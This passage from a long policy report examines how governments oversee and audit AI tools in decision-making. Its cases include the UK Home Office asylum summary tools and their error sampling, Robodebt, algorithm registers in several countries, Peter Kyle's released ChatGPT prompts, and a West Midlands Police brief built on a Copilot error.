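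The trial would need about 100 officials, which is manageable. Suppose untrained officials keep 60% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, and researchers want to detect a rise to 75%. Each group would need about 150 decisions in which the official was right at first and the AI was wrong. If each official made six of these, 25 people per group would be enough in theory, and 50 would allow for the similarity between one person's answers. The same 100 officials could be used to test both training and the format of briefs. Few governments could recruit that many ministers and department heads, so the trial would have to include the ranks just below them.

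Deciding how many errors to include is harder. In the trials with doctors, half of the recommendations contained planted errors, which is far more than officials should meet at work and may have put participants on guard. A test with one wrong recommendation in twenty would be more realistic, but an official would have to read 200 briefs to encounter ten errors. Researchers could reduce the burden by spreading short exercises over several months. They should then test everyone again with a newer model, because by then officials will have used AI at work without noticing many mistakes, and the kinds of mistakes AI makes will have changed.

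## Does pressure to save time and money weaken checking?

A trained official with a well-designed brief still needs time to check it, and departments often adopt AI to save time. They may gradually cut the time spent on checking too, without anyone deciding that they should. The table divides this process into stages and summarizes the evidence for each. Most of the evidence comes from the AI tools that Britain's Home Office uses on asylum claims and from Australia's Robodebt scheme. Both involve casework, but ministers and senior civil servants approved and defended the systems.

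| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A department approves a tool on condition that people check its output | Documented for the asylum tools |
| It counts the time the tool frees as a saving | Documented |
| It cuts staff or raises targets to match | Budgets and targets have tightened, but no public document ties this to the asylum tools |
| Checking competes with output for the remaining time | Strong, though the pressure is older than the tools |
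| Officials check less | Mixed, because some checks shrank and others grew |
| Staff lose the skill of doing the work unaided | Inference |
| Leaders see how much the department produces but not how often it is wrong | Partial, because leaders had some error figures and lacked others |

### What the asylum pilot measured

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its officials interview each claimant, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. One AI tool summarises these transcripts, and another searches the department's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries.

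The department tried both tools between May and December 2024. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers with the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. That implies reviews took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Participants logged their own cases, and the department chose their units based on which were available.

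During the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers later scored a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tools. This suggests that the tools don't lower decision quality when specialists remove faulty summaries first, but it can't show that quality would hold if the specialists stopped.

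The 23 minutes also include only the decision-maker's time. Suppose a specialist needs 72 minutes to check a summary, because the only way to find an omission is to read the whole transcript. Checking every summary would then take three times as long as the tool saves. Checking one in ten would take about 7 minutes per case on average, reducing the saving to 16 minutes, and checking one in three would use up the entire saving. A faster specialist would use up less of it, but the tool probably saves time only if the department leaves most summaries unchecked.

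The department's main safeguard is therefore the decision-maker. Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to parliament in April 2026, that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth (2026) objects in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that decision-makers read it instead of the transcript.

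The objection is a good one, though there is an innocent explanation. Many decision-makers conducted the interview themselves, and a summary may refresh their memory and help them read the transcript faster. But the pilot summaries lacked references to the transcript, which the designers had left out to keep the tool simple. Decision-makers who doubted a sentence had to search for its source, and some said they saved little time as a result.

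The evaluators looked for over-reliance by interviewing users, which is a weak way to detect it. None of the users felt that the summary had influenced their decisions.

The evaluators recommended continuous monitoring early in any rollout and a full evaluation afterwards. They said they needed a larger sample to judge value for money. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reported that on the day the evaluation came out, the asylum minister, Angela Eagle, told the radio station LBC that the tools meant "significant increases in productivity". The government also briefed the press that the summaries would save "44 years of time".

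### What happened after the rollout

The search tool reached all asylum decision-makers by July 2025, and the summary tool went into operation in late April 2026. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, spent six months investigating them with the help of two members of parliament. It campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it has a reason to present the tools in a bad light. But *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which it published in October 2026, takes its main figures from ministers' answers and letters and from freedom of information responses, so most of the underlying numbers come from the department itself.

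Open Rights Group found that Home Office experts had checked just 203 of the summaries generated between April and July, or 0.3% based on an estimated 70,000 cases, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of the 203, 45 (22%) failed the first assessment. Experts examined 56 summaries a second time and failed 30.

The 0.3% figure is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. Illingworth explains that the 70,000 figure is an average monthly caseload of 17,515 multiplied by four. The number of people waiting for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 in November 2025, so 70,000 new summaries in four months seems too many. The monthly figures may count the same waiting cases more than once. If the tool wrote 20,000 summaries, for example, the experts checked about 1% of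 them.

The 22% failure rate is also hard to compare with the pilot's 9%. Specialists in the pilot removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. After the rollout, experts failed a summary if they found it useless for getting to know the case or gave it a low score for factual consistency. They also scored it on whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score there was not enough to fail it. The 22% may include accurate summaries that were no use, and may exclude summaries that seemed useful but omitted something as important as an episode of torture. Open Rights Group says error rates have risen since the pilot, which is plausible but hard to confirm from two tests that measured different things.

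Norris answered that the summary tool is only an aid and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. Those checks include whether the decision-maker considered every document, and staff can report faulty output from the search tool to a dedicated inbox. He said the department was setting up the same arrangements for summaries, and in another answer he promised further evaluations. Checks on decisions can catch a summary error that ends up in the decision letter. They are less likely to reveal that the summary, and therefore the letter, left out a fact, unless the reviewer also reads the transcript.

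According to Illingworth, the inbox received seven reports in four months. If close to a fifth of the summaries were faulty, staff either missed most of the faults or didn't report them.

Norris also said in April that experts were still testing the search tool. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that they had stopped by August. This is the clearest case of a check disappearing after a rollout, though the published accounts give no reason, and lack of money may not have been the cause. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit, saying the tools are still at an early stage. In June the information regulator, the ICO, had upheld the department's refusal to release more about the pilot evaluation (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

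The group found that the average number of initial decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures count against ministers' promises of productivity and against the view that the tools have pushed cases through too fast. But they can't isolate the tools' effect, because a shorter queue leaves fewer cases to decide and staff losses could slow the rest.

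### How much a small sample can show

A simple calculation shows how little a few checks can reveal. Suppose a department checks 30 of 10,000 summaries, chosen at random, and 1% of all the summaries contain a serious error. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a sound summary, so

chance of finding no serious error = 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

A hundred claimants would have a seriously wrong summary on file, and the minister would most likely hear that the checks had found none.

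| Summaries checked | Chance of finding none if 1% are seriously wrong | Chance of finding none if 0.1% are seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 203 | 13% | 82% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Almost zero | 5% |

The table's figures hold if the checks cover a small part of a very large number of summaries and reviewers recognise every serious error they see. The number of checks then matters far more than the share of summaries checked, so 300 random checks reveal about as much about 100,000 summaries as about 10,000. The Home Office's sample was therefore better than the figure of 0.3% suggests, because 203 checks would usually detect a problem that affects one summary in a hundred.

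They would be much worse at catching errors concentrated in a small group. If the tool handled one interpreter's language badly, and 2% of interviews were in that language, the sample would contain about four of them, and all four could be fine by chance.

In this case the checks did find problems. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate was probably between 17% and 28%. Ministers could have known by late summer that many summaries were failing the department's own test. The more important question is what the department had to do about it. In the pilot, a faulty summary never reached the decision-maker, but the Home Office does not seem to have published a failure rate at which it would suspend the tool during the rollout.

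### Targets, budgets and short careers

The Home Office included the savings in its plans early. The UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) appeared in June 2025, six weeks after the pilot evaluation recommended a larger sample. They commit the department to efficiency gains of £533 million a year by 2028–29. £380 million of this should come from changes to its structure and workforce, including more automation and AI. In its *Home Office overview 2024-25* (2025), the National Audit Office expects the department's day-to-day spending to fall by 1.7% a year in real terms until 2028–29, or about 5% over three years.

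Neither document gives a figure for AI alone or for the asylum tools. Some of the gains do not have to release cash, and the plan allows the mix to change. The department also expects automation to free staff for more complex tasks, which could include checking. The documents therefore show that the department was relying on savings from AI before it knew how much AI would save, but they do not show that it cut asylum staff because of these tools.

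There is much better evidence that checking competes with output. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined asylum decisions between June and December 2025. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports a survey in which 84% of decision-makers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, 2% said quality and 11% said both. In July 2025 managers raised productivity targets although no core unit was meeting its quality target, which was for 75% of decisions to earn one of the top two of five grades. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions reached those grades in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's figure was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two.

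Hurrying also created more work later. When inspectors looked at asylum casework in 2021, interviews had no time limit and 2.1% had to be followed by another interview. The Home Office introduced a two-hour format in 2023, and between October 2024 and June 2025 almost 18% needed a further interview. The department replied that officials had been able to take up to three hours where necessary since November 2024. Other things had also changed, including the interviewers' experience, but a manager who counted only the length of first interviews would have recorded a saving and missed the extra interviews.

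Only six of the 252 respondents had used the summary tool, so it can have caused hardly any of this pressure. The inspection shows the working conditions into which the tool was introduced. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews without permission, and 15% of respondents reported using AI tools other than the two official ones. Staff who can't meet their targets have an obvious motive to use such tools, but the inspectors did not establish why staff used them.

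The evidence that samples are shrinking is mixed. The department lowered its target for routine checks of decisions from 3.5% to 2%, but it also began checking 2% of interviews. A second layer of checks, in which senior caseworkers review the specialists who do the routine checks, shrank more clearly. Some units were not doing these reviews. Across the core units, reviews of checks on decisions fell from 502 in the year to March 2025 to 258 in the year to October, while reviews of checks on interviews rose from 87 to 133. The two periods overlap by five months, so the recent fall was probably steeper than the totals show.

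Loss of skill is the step in the chain with the weakest evidence. Nobody appears to have measured whether the tools have made asylum officials worse at reading a transcript unaided. The fear is reasonable, because a person who always starts from a summary gets less practice at deciding which of fifty pages matter, and needs that skill to notice what a summary has left out.

At the Home Office, staff may never acquire the skill. Decision-makers left at a rate of 42% a year between April 2024 and May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the job. If the department replaced them at the same rate, then within a year of the summary tool's launch, up to four in ten decision-makers could be people who joined after it. Most decision-makers already found semi-scripted interview guides helpful, partly because the guides filled gaps in their training. The department could measure the effect by having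 each official decide a few cases a month without a summary and comparing the quality scores for those decisions over time.

The same problem could develop among the people who brief ministers. An analyst who has never reviewed forty studies has little idea what a good summary of that many should contain. The NAO's *Effective government workforce planning is key* urges departments to plan now for the skills that AI will require. Those plans should include keeping some people who can do the work without AI.

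### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a promised saving can keep a flawed system running, though it used no language model and its method was simple arithmetic. The social services minister proposed it in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits, according to the catalogue entry for the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

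The flaw was a method called income averaging. The system took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Averaging showed her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000.

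Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated such a mismatch themselves, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Much of the expected saving came from dropping the staff's check.

In 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department that ran benefits, worried that colleagues were putting the robodebt proposal forward without testing it with policy, legal or outside experts. Jason Ryman, a director, shared her reservations but felt time pressure to move it along, as Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

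The doubts were justified. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) says the scheme was rushed, with remarkably little interest in whether it was legal. It criticises how far public servants went to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings", and it found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the overall verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

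Senior politicians missed chances to find out whether the scheme was lawful. The commission concluded that Christian Porter, a former social services minister, should at least have told his department to give him any legal advice it held on the scheme, the Goulburn Post reported. The commission also accused another minister, Alan Tudge, of using the media to discourage criticism. A minister who asks for legal advice late has a reason to fear it, because stopping the scheme would leave the budget without the expected savings.

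Robodebt supports some stages of the chain better than others. Larger samples would have made little difference, since a single case of irregular earnings was enough to expose the flaw. The scheme also provides little evidence about automation bias, because the error was in a rule that people had chosen. It does show that error reports achieve little when they come from junior staff and senior people have already promised the savings. The dishonesty makes Robodebt an extreme case, but an ordinary department could get a similar result without anyone hiding anything, if people put off asking questions.

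### Pressure without AI

The best reason to doubt the mechanism is that the pressure predates the Home Office's AI tools, and managers would still want more decisions per week without them. The ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework*, the border inspectorate's account of its 2023 visit, says inspectors had already found staff under pressure to meet targets in 2021. Tuckett notes that both earlier inspections described a "relentless" focus on productivity.

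The tools should therefore be compared with the reading officials actually have time to do. An official with 72 quiet minutes for each transcript might do better without a summary, but one with 40 minutes and a target to meet will skim, and a summary could direct her to the passages that matter. The pilot did not test this, because it measured how fast people worked rather than how much they found in a fixed time.

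Some tools also save time on work that is easier to check. Gareth Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, said AI that removes sensitive information from police video and audio had saved officers significant time, according to Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*. A reviewer can see a face that the software failed to blur, but can't tell from a summary alone that a fact is missing. Saving time does not necessarily mean that officers used it for more careful work. Davies said his office would examine whether departments achieve the expected benefits and service quality from AI.

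Checking may also be easier to protect than the mechanism implies. In their 2023 report, the inspectors told the Home Office to meet its target for routine quality checks. In the year to March 2024, reviewers in the core units checked 998 decisions and found 45% satisfactory. The next year they checked 3,069 and found 51% satisfactory, and the share reached 54% in the year to October 2025.

This is the closest thing to a success in the available evidence, but it is only partial. The checks covered decisions rather than AI summaries, and nobody has shown that they caused the improvement. Staff hired in a rush during 2023 may have just gained experience. Still, a department under heavy pressure for output tripled its checks within a year of outsiders asking about a specific number. The department itself later lowered that number from 3.5% to 2%, which suggests that the manager who has to pay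 for the checks should not set the quota.

### Writing the checks into the approval

A government could make a fixed amount of checking a condition of using a tool. The asylum evaluation recommended monitoring but didn't specify how much, so almost any activity could count as compliance. Under a stricter approval, the government would specify how many summaries experts must check each month and the failure rate at which it would suspend the tool. It would also set aside money for the checks before calculating the savings.

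Reviewing a sample of the summaries would take a modest share of the time they save. At the pilot's rate, 10,000 summaries save about 3,800 hours. A tenth of that time would allow roughly 320 full reviews at 72 minutes each, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error if 1% of the summaries contain one. If the summaries save less time than the pilot suggested, the same number of reviews would take a larger share of the saving, and it would be useful to know this before the Treasury cut the budget.

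Sampling works less well for ministerial briefs, because there are fewer of them and they differ more. Suppose a minister receives 2,000 AI-assisted briefs a year and her office fully rechecks one a week. If 1% contain a serious error, there is a 59% chance that the office would find none of the 20 flawed briefs in a year. It would learn something about how carefully staff work, but it would still have to check the main claims in any brief on which a large decision depends. Those checks would require later deadlines, so the minister would have to accept receiving some papers a day later.

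Outside enforcement costs money too. In September 2025 the ICIBI announced that its budget would no longer pay for the 30 staff it had been meant to have for the past decade, so it would inspect less. David Bolt, then the chief inspector, understood that the Home Office had to make significant savings but hoped it could still be persuaded that reducing independent scrutiny was "a false economy".

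## Can AI's part in a government decision be traced afterwards?

An auditor of a government decision made with AI has to establish which systems the government uses, what AI contributed to the decision, and whether that contribution was sound. Checking whether it was sound takes tests with known answers. The first two questions depend on records, and governments have put much more effort into describing their systems than into documenting individual decisions. For example, a member of the public can look up which models a British government chatbot ran on, but can't find out whether anyone used it for a paper that persuaded a minister.

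### What the British register lists

Several governments publish an algorithm register, which lists and describes the AI and other algorithmic systems they use. Britain's is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Departments publish a form for each tool on the government's website, covering the tool's owner, purpose, role in decisions, models, data and risks. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard is compulsory for central departments and some of their agencies. Other public bodies, such as police forces and councils, do not have to take part.

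In February 2026, Ian Murray, then a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), explained how the standard is enforced, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The standard is policy, not law. A team that wants money for a tool within its scope must first promise to publish a record. This gives the Treasury's spending controls some force, but an AI feature added in an update to software the department already pays for may never need a funding request.

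Murray also said that the government has no single compulsory mechanism for counting every AI tool it uses. Asked in another question that month whether his department kept a register of AI systems across government, he pointed to the ATRS (Parallel Parliament). The ATRS is not a full register, because it covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public. In November 2026, Thomas reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates.

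Scotland's rule, as written, is broader. Its ministers have made a separate AI register compulsory, and the Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* says that public bodies must record all AI use that is not centrally delivered, including systems still in development.

One British record shows what an auditor can and cannot learn from a register. DSIT's *Redbox*, published in April 2025, describes a chatbot that over 2,000 people used in 10 Downing Street, the Cabinet Office and DSIT. It names the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and reports that users had the chatbot process 7,000 documents in one month. It also warns that Redbox converts every file to plain text and may lose tables and footnotes. This matters because analysts often put their caveats in footnotes.

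The record is much less useful on Redbox's role in decisions. The entry reads "no decision making process integration", because each user chooses what to ask and what to do with the answer. Elsewhere, the same form lists help with decisions and policy development among Redbox's benefits. Both statements can be true, since no procedure obliged anyone to consult it, but an auditor can't learn anything about a particular submission from either.

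DSIT also answered "No" to the form's question about external suppliers, although every model came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It presumably meant that its own team had built the interface. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* found that DSIT representatives similarly described their arrangements with AI companies as "collaborations", not procurement. Anyone who relied on that field to search the register for tools that depend on one American company would miss Redbox.

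### How Canada scores a system

Under the Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department completes an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system is put into use, and publishes the result. Some questions add points for risk, such as whether the decision affects people's liberty or is hard to reverse, and others give points for mitigation, such as consultation and data quality checks.

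If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. It then converts the score to a percentage of the maximum, which determines which of four levels the system falls into. Each level has its own duties.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may make it | No special approval |
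| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may make it | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make it | The department's top civil servant |
| IV | 76–100% | Normally at least two experts | A person must make it | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose the maximum is 200 points and a system that assesses housing grants scores 104. That is 52%, so it falls in Level III. If its mitigation answers reach the 80% mark, the calculation becomes

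104 × 0.85 = 88.4, and 88.4 / 200 ≈ 44%

The system is now in Level II, so the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision, or its top civil servant to approve the launch. With 79% of the mitigation points, the system would have received no deduction. A department near a boundary therefore has a strong reason to find one more mitigation point, and it fills in the questionnaire itself. Publication is the main protection against generous answers, because a rival expert or a journalist can compare the answers with the system.

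Still, unlike the British form, the scoring ties a description to requirements, so an auditor can check whether the department did what its level required. But the directive covers only administrative decisions about particular clients, such as a grant applicant. It doesn't cover a submission on national housing policy, no matter how much of the text a chatbot wrote.

### American inventories and European logs

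American federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which adds duties for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, or safety. The agency must then test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must now stop any high-impact use that falls short unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver, which the agency must report to OMB.

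A lot depends on what counts as the "principal basis" for a decision. An agency head who cancels a programme after reading a brief can say that the principal basis was the staff's recommendation, even if the staff took it from a model. To test that claim, an auditor would need a record of how the staff wrote the brief, which the inventory doesn't include.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a record of events. Suppliers of high-risk systems must build them to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Those organisations must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Public authorities must register their use of these systems in an EU database, though entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

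These duties were due to start in August 2026. The amendments that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as deciding on benefits or asylum claims. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already in service. Advising a minister on policy is not a listed use, so the logging duty would usually not apply to a ministerial brief even after it takes effect.

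| Scheme | What it records | Status in December 2026 | An AI-assisted cabinet brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, ATRS | One form for each tool | In force as policy | The tool may appear, the brief will not |
| Canada, impact assessment | A scored questionnaire for each system | In force as policy | Outside the scope |
| US, inventory and M-25-21 | A yearly list of uses, with extra duties for high-impact ones | In force | The use may appear, with extra duties only if AI was a principal basis |
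| EU AI Act | Automatic logs and registration for high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 | Usually outside the scope |

Defence is largely exempt from the American and European schemes, and secrecy can have the same effect elsewhere. In October 2024 the British armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, disclosed that AI was helping to analyse more than 8,000 responses to the Strategic Defence Review, about 2.2 million words in all. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* reported that the review's secretariat said the system ran in an isolated part of the cloud, but refused to name the program or its owner, or to disclose the contract's value. Pollard said only the three people leading the review decided on the drafting.

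The secrecy may be justified, but it prevents outsiders from testing the model or learning which responses the analysis played down. An inspector with clearance could read all 2.2 million words and compare them with what the reviewers received. At 250 words a minute, the reading would take one person about 147 hours, or four working weeks, which is a short time for checking a document that sets a country's defence policy.

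### The file behind one submission

Tracing a single decision requires an audit trail, and the transport ministry's paper on rural buses shows what that trail must contain. Suppose the decision became large enough to go to cabinet, and two years later an auditor asks why ministers chose the reduced subsidy.

| Step in the submission | What the file should hold | What the auditor could establish |
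|---|---|---|
| A model summarises forty studies | The files as uploaded, the full prompt, the model and version, the date, the unedited summary | Whether the model dropped the contrary study or the analyst never uploaded it |
| The demand system forecasts passengers | The system's version, its input data, the output with its margin of error | Whether the table in the paper matches the output |
| A chatbot suggests three options | The prompt, the answer and any earlier attempts | Whether the analyst had asked for a middle option |
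| A manager shortens the paper with AI | Both versions and the instruction | When the warning about small villages disappeared |
| Lawyers and finance officials clear it | Names, dates, and the claims that each person compared with a source | Which claims nobody checked |
| The minister asks a chatbot for a second opinion | The conversation, with any notes the chatbot held about her | Whether she had revealed her preference first |

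The record needs to include discarded answers, which are easy to forget. If the analyst asked for options five times and kept the set that suited the department, a record of only the last attempt would make the choice look like the model's. For the same reason, it needs to include material the user doesn't see, such as the supplier's standing instructions and the pages the chatbot found on the web. A department may not be able to obtain all of this, but it can note what it could not get.

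The file can show that the reduced subsidy first appeared in a chatbot's answer, but not that ministers would have chosen something else without it. They may have wanted a compromise from the start. A short note of each minister's view, written before the paper circulated, and ordinary minutes of the discussion would help an auditor judge how the paper affected the decision.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. At an assumed two megabytes each, the 7,000 documents that Redbox users processed in a month would fit on a cheap memory stick. Staff time is the main expense, because people must label what matters and later sort out what the government may release.

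### When the model is no longer there

When an AI summary has left out a contrary study, an auditor who has the prompt may want to run it twenty times, because any single answer depends partly on chance. If the study is missing from two of the twenty summaries, the analyst was unlucky. If it is missing from all of them, the model or the prompt has a systematic fault, which other briefs written the same way probably share.

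This works only with the same model. Suppliers often replace a model without renaming the product, and they eventually withdraw old versions. Redbox's developers released a new version of the tool more than once a week, and its users could switch between models. If a file is marked only "summarised with Redbox", the summary could have come from any of several models and dozens of versions of the tool.

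Running the old prompt on a newer model can be worse than not running it, because the newer model will probably write a better summary. If that summary includes a contrary study that the original left out, an auditor may wrongly conclude that ministers saw it. The stored output is the only reliable evidence of what they read. A department's contract can require the supplier to record the model version with every answer, give notice of model changes and hand over the logs when the contract ends.

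Deleting records causes the same loss sooner. Redbox kept users' inputs for 30 days, and not even administrators could read them. This protected sensitive drafts from colleagues and hackers, but the record would disappear long before anyone was likely to want it. In England, a claimant generally has up to three months to seek judicial review of a decision, and checking the bus forecast would take a year or two of passenger numbers. The European minimum of six months would preserve the record for the lawsuit, but it could still be deleted before the forecast could be checked.

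Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) quotes Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at the law firm, who found it "surprising" that the government said it couldn't retrieve prompts from its own systems. He was commenting on a New Scientist report that departments kept no record of what civil servants had typed into Redbox.

When officials use personal AI accounts, their department has no control over the record. If an adviser drafts the options with AI on her own phone, a foreign company holds the conversation under her private login. The department doesn't know that the conversation exists, and she can delete it. British rules now allow ministers, advisers and officials to use only tools that their department has approved for official business, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*. Staff may not follow such a rule; asylum staff, for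 example, have used ChatGPT without permission.

American law offers a possible fallback. A federal official who conducts government business from a private messaging account must copy the message to an official account within 20 days. The rule is meant to save the record even when people break the ban. But it was written for messages between individuals, so it probably doesn't cover conversations with a chatbot, and Congress would have to extend it.

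### Peter Kyle's seven prompts

The best-known release of a minister's chatbot records came about because the minister had talked about using one. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the website PoliticsHome that he used ChatGPT at work. On 14 January 2025 his department received a request for his entire history under the Freedom of Information Act. Chris Stokel-Walker of New Scientist was behind the idea, according to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*

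The department refused at first. DSIT's *Response* (2025) of 11 February explains that Kyle's history mixed private and official conversations. Only the official ones counted as information the department "held", because the law requires a connection between the information and the authority's work. Separating them in the full data export would take more than 24 hours, the limit beyond which a central department may refuse on grounds of cost. But officials suggested a narrower wording they could answer, and a new request went in that day.

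On 11 March DSIT released seven prompts with their answers. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of those had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion meant, asked for an explanation of antimatter for someone without a scientific background, and asked how to explain "quantum" briefly. In the only prompt that came close to policy, he asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons and a list of remedies, including government grants and training.

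The department based its decision to release Kyle's ChatGPT prompts on what they were about, not on the device he used. It relied on a clause covering information that another person holds on an authority's behalf, so in principle an official prompt on a minister's own phone is covered too. *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts*, a commentary reposted on johansen.se, instead attributed the release to his use of a government device. It also reported that he had asked for a draft speech, but the released text contains no speech.

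The release is a thin audit trail. It omits the model version, and it has no dates, so nobody can tell whether Kyle read the ten reasons before or after his department made plans for small businesses. The department decided which prompts were official, and outsiders could not check its selection. The seven prompts show that a minister used ChatGPT to learn the basics of his subject, which seems a sensible use, but they don't show whether any answer affected a decision.

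Later requests produced less information. In April 2025 DSIT refused a request for chatbot records from ministers across the government. In reply to another, it said its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. That request named only ChatGPT, so DSIT did not say whether they had used Redbox or Copilot.

In Kyle's case, the consumer product had kept a history that the department could export and search, whereas Redbox would have deleted the same conversation after 30 days. Moving ministers to approved tools is good for security, but it makes their use of AI harder to trace unless the department also keeps the logs.

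### The match that never took place

A much more consequential example came from West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, in the autumn of 2025. According to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, it was announced on 16 October that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend its match at Aston Villa on 6 November. A safety advisory group led by Birmingham City Council was responsible for the decision, but Craig Guildford, the chief constable in charge of the force's thousands of people, had to defend the force's advice before parliament.

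The force's case for the ban cited a past match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham that had never taken place. When Guildford first appeared before the committee, on 1 December, the MP Paul Kohler asked whether somebody had done an AI search and put the result straight in. "No, not at all," Guildford replied, adding that the force made a very comprehensive assessment. On 6 January 2026, according to *Police chief admits misleading MPs after AI used in justification*, he again denied the use of AI and told the committee that an officer had found the match through Google.

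He then wrote to the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, to correct the record. He said he had learned on the Friday after the second hearing that the false result came from Microsoft Copilot. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* noted that this was the first time he had acknowledged AI's part in the intelligence material behind the ban. His letter came almost three months after the announcement and two months after the match.

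In his letter, Guildford attributes his false answers to what he knew at the time. If that is right, the head of a police force went before parliament twice to defend a document without knowing where one of its claims came from. A source line beside the claim, naming Copilot and giving the date and the prompt, would have shown him the origin before the first hearing. It might also have prevented the mistake, because an officer who sees that a chatbot supplied a football fixture has a reason to look it up, which takes a minute.

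A register would not have helped the committee find out that someone had used Copilot for this report. The ATRS is optional for police forces, and an entry for Copilot would have shown only that the force had an AI assistant.

The missing AI record was part of a wider failure to write things down. Guildford agreed at the January hearing that the turning point had been a conversation with Dutch police on 1 October about disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that nobody took minutes of that conversation. Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson made notes and put them in an email that he said was from 9 October. The advisory group had already met on 7 October, and its minutes record a preference for a ban "in the absence of intelligence". Wilkinson insisted that he had told the meeting about the Dutch conversation.

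The force's account of events in Amsterdam was disputed, and Kohler had a list of eleven contested claims. In February 2026 the committee reported that it had seen confidential evidence about where some of them came from. Harris (2026), in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, describes the finding that Copilot had led to more of the inaccurate material. This made AI's apparent part in the decision considerably larger, because events in Amsterdam were central to the case for the ban and a false fixture was only a detail.

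The evidence does not show that Copilot caused the ban. The Independent's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs* reported that the committee also thought local political pressure might have played a part, because councillors had a "disproportionate opportunity to exert influence". The police inspectorate found that the force had overstated the threat from the fans and understated the threat to them. Officers who already favoured a ban may have had little reason to question a search result that supported it. Complete Copilot logs would show what the officers asked and when, which could help establish whether they favoured a ban before they saw the AI material.

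The inspectorate called the force's record keeping "poor", according to the home secretary's statement in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*. Guildford, the chief constable, lost his post. The police watchdog opened an investigation of Guildford, officers and staff, and wrote to MPs about it in August 2026, according to the listing for the Home Affairs Committee's *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct* (2026).

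### Candour and complete records

Many officials would resist a complete audit trail, and their objection is serious. To give good advice, they need to be able to consider bad ideas. An official who expects every draft to appear in a newspaper will write less down, and a minister who expects mockery will stop asking basic questions. This objection applies even more to chatbots than to email, because using a chatbot can be close to thinking aloud. Kyle's question about antimatter was reasonable for a science minister without a science background, but his colleagues may have learned to ask such questions on a private phone.

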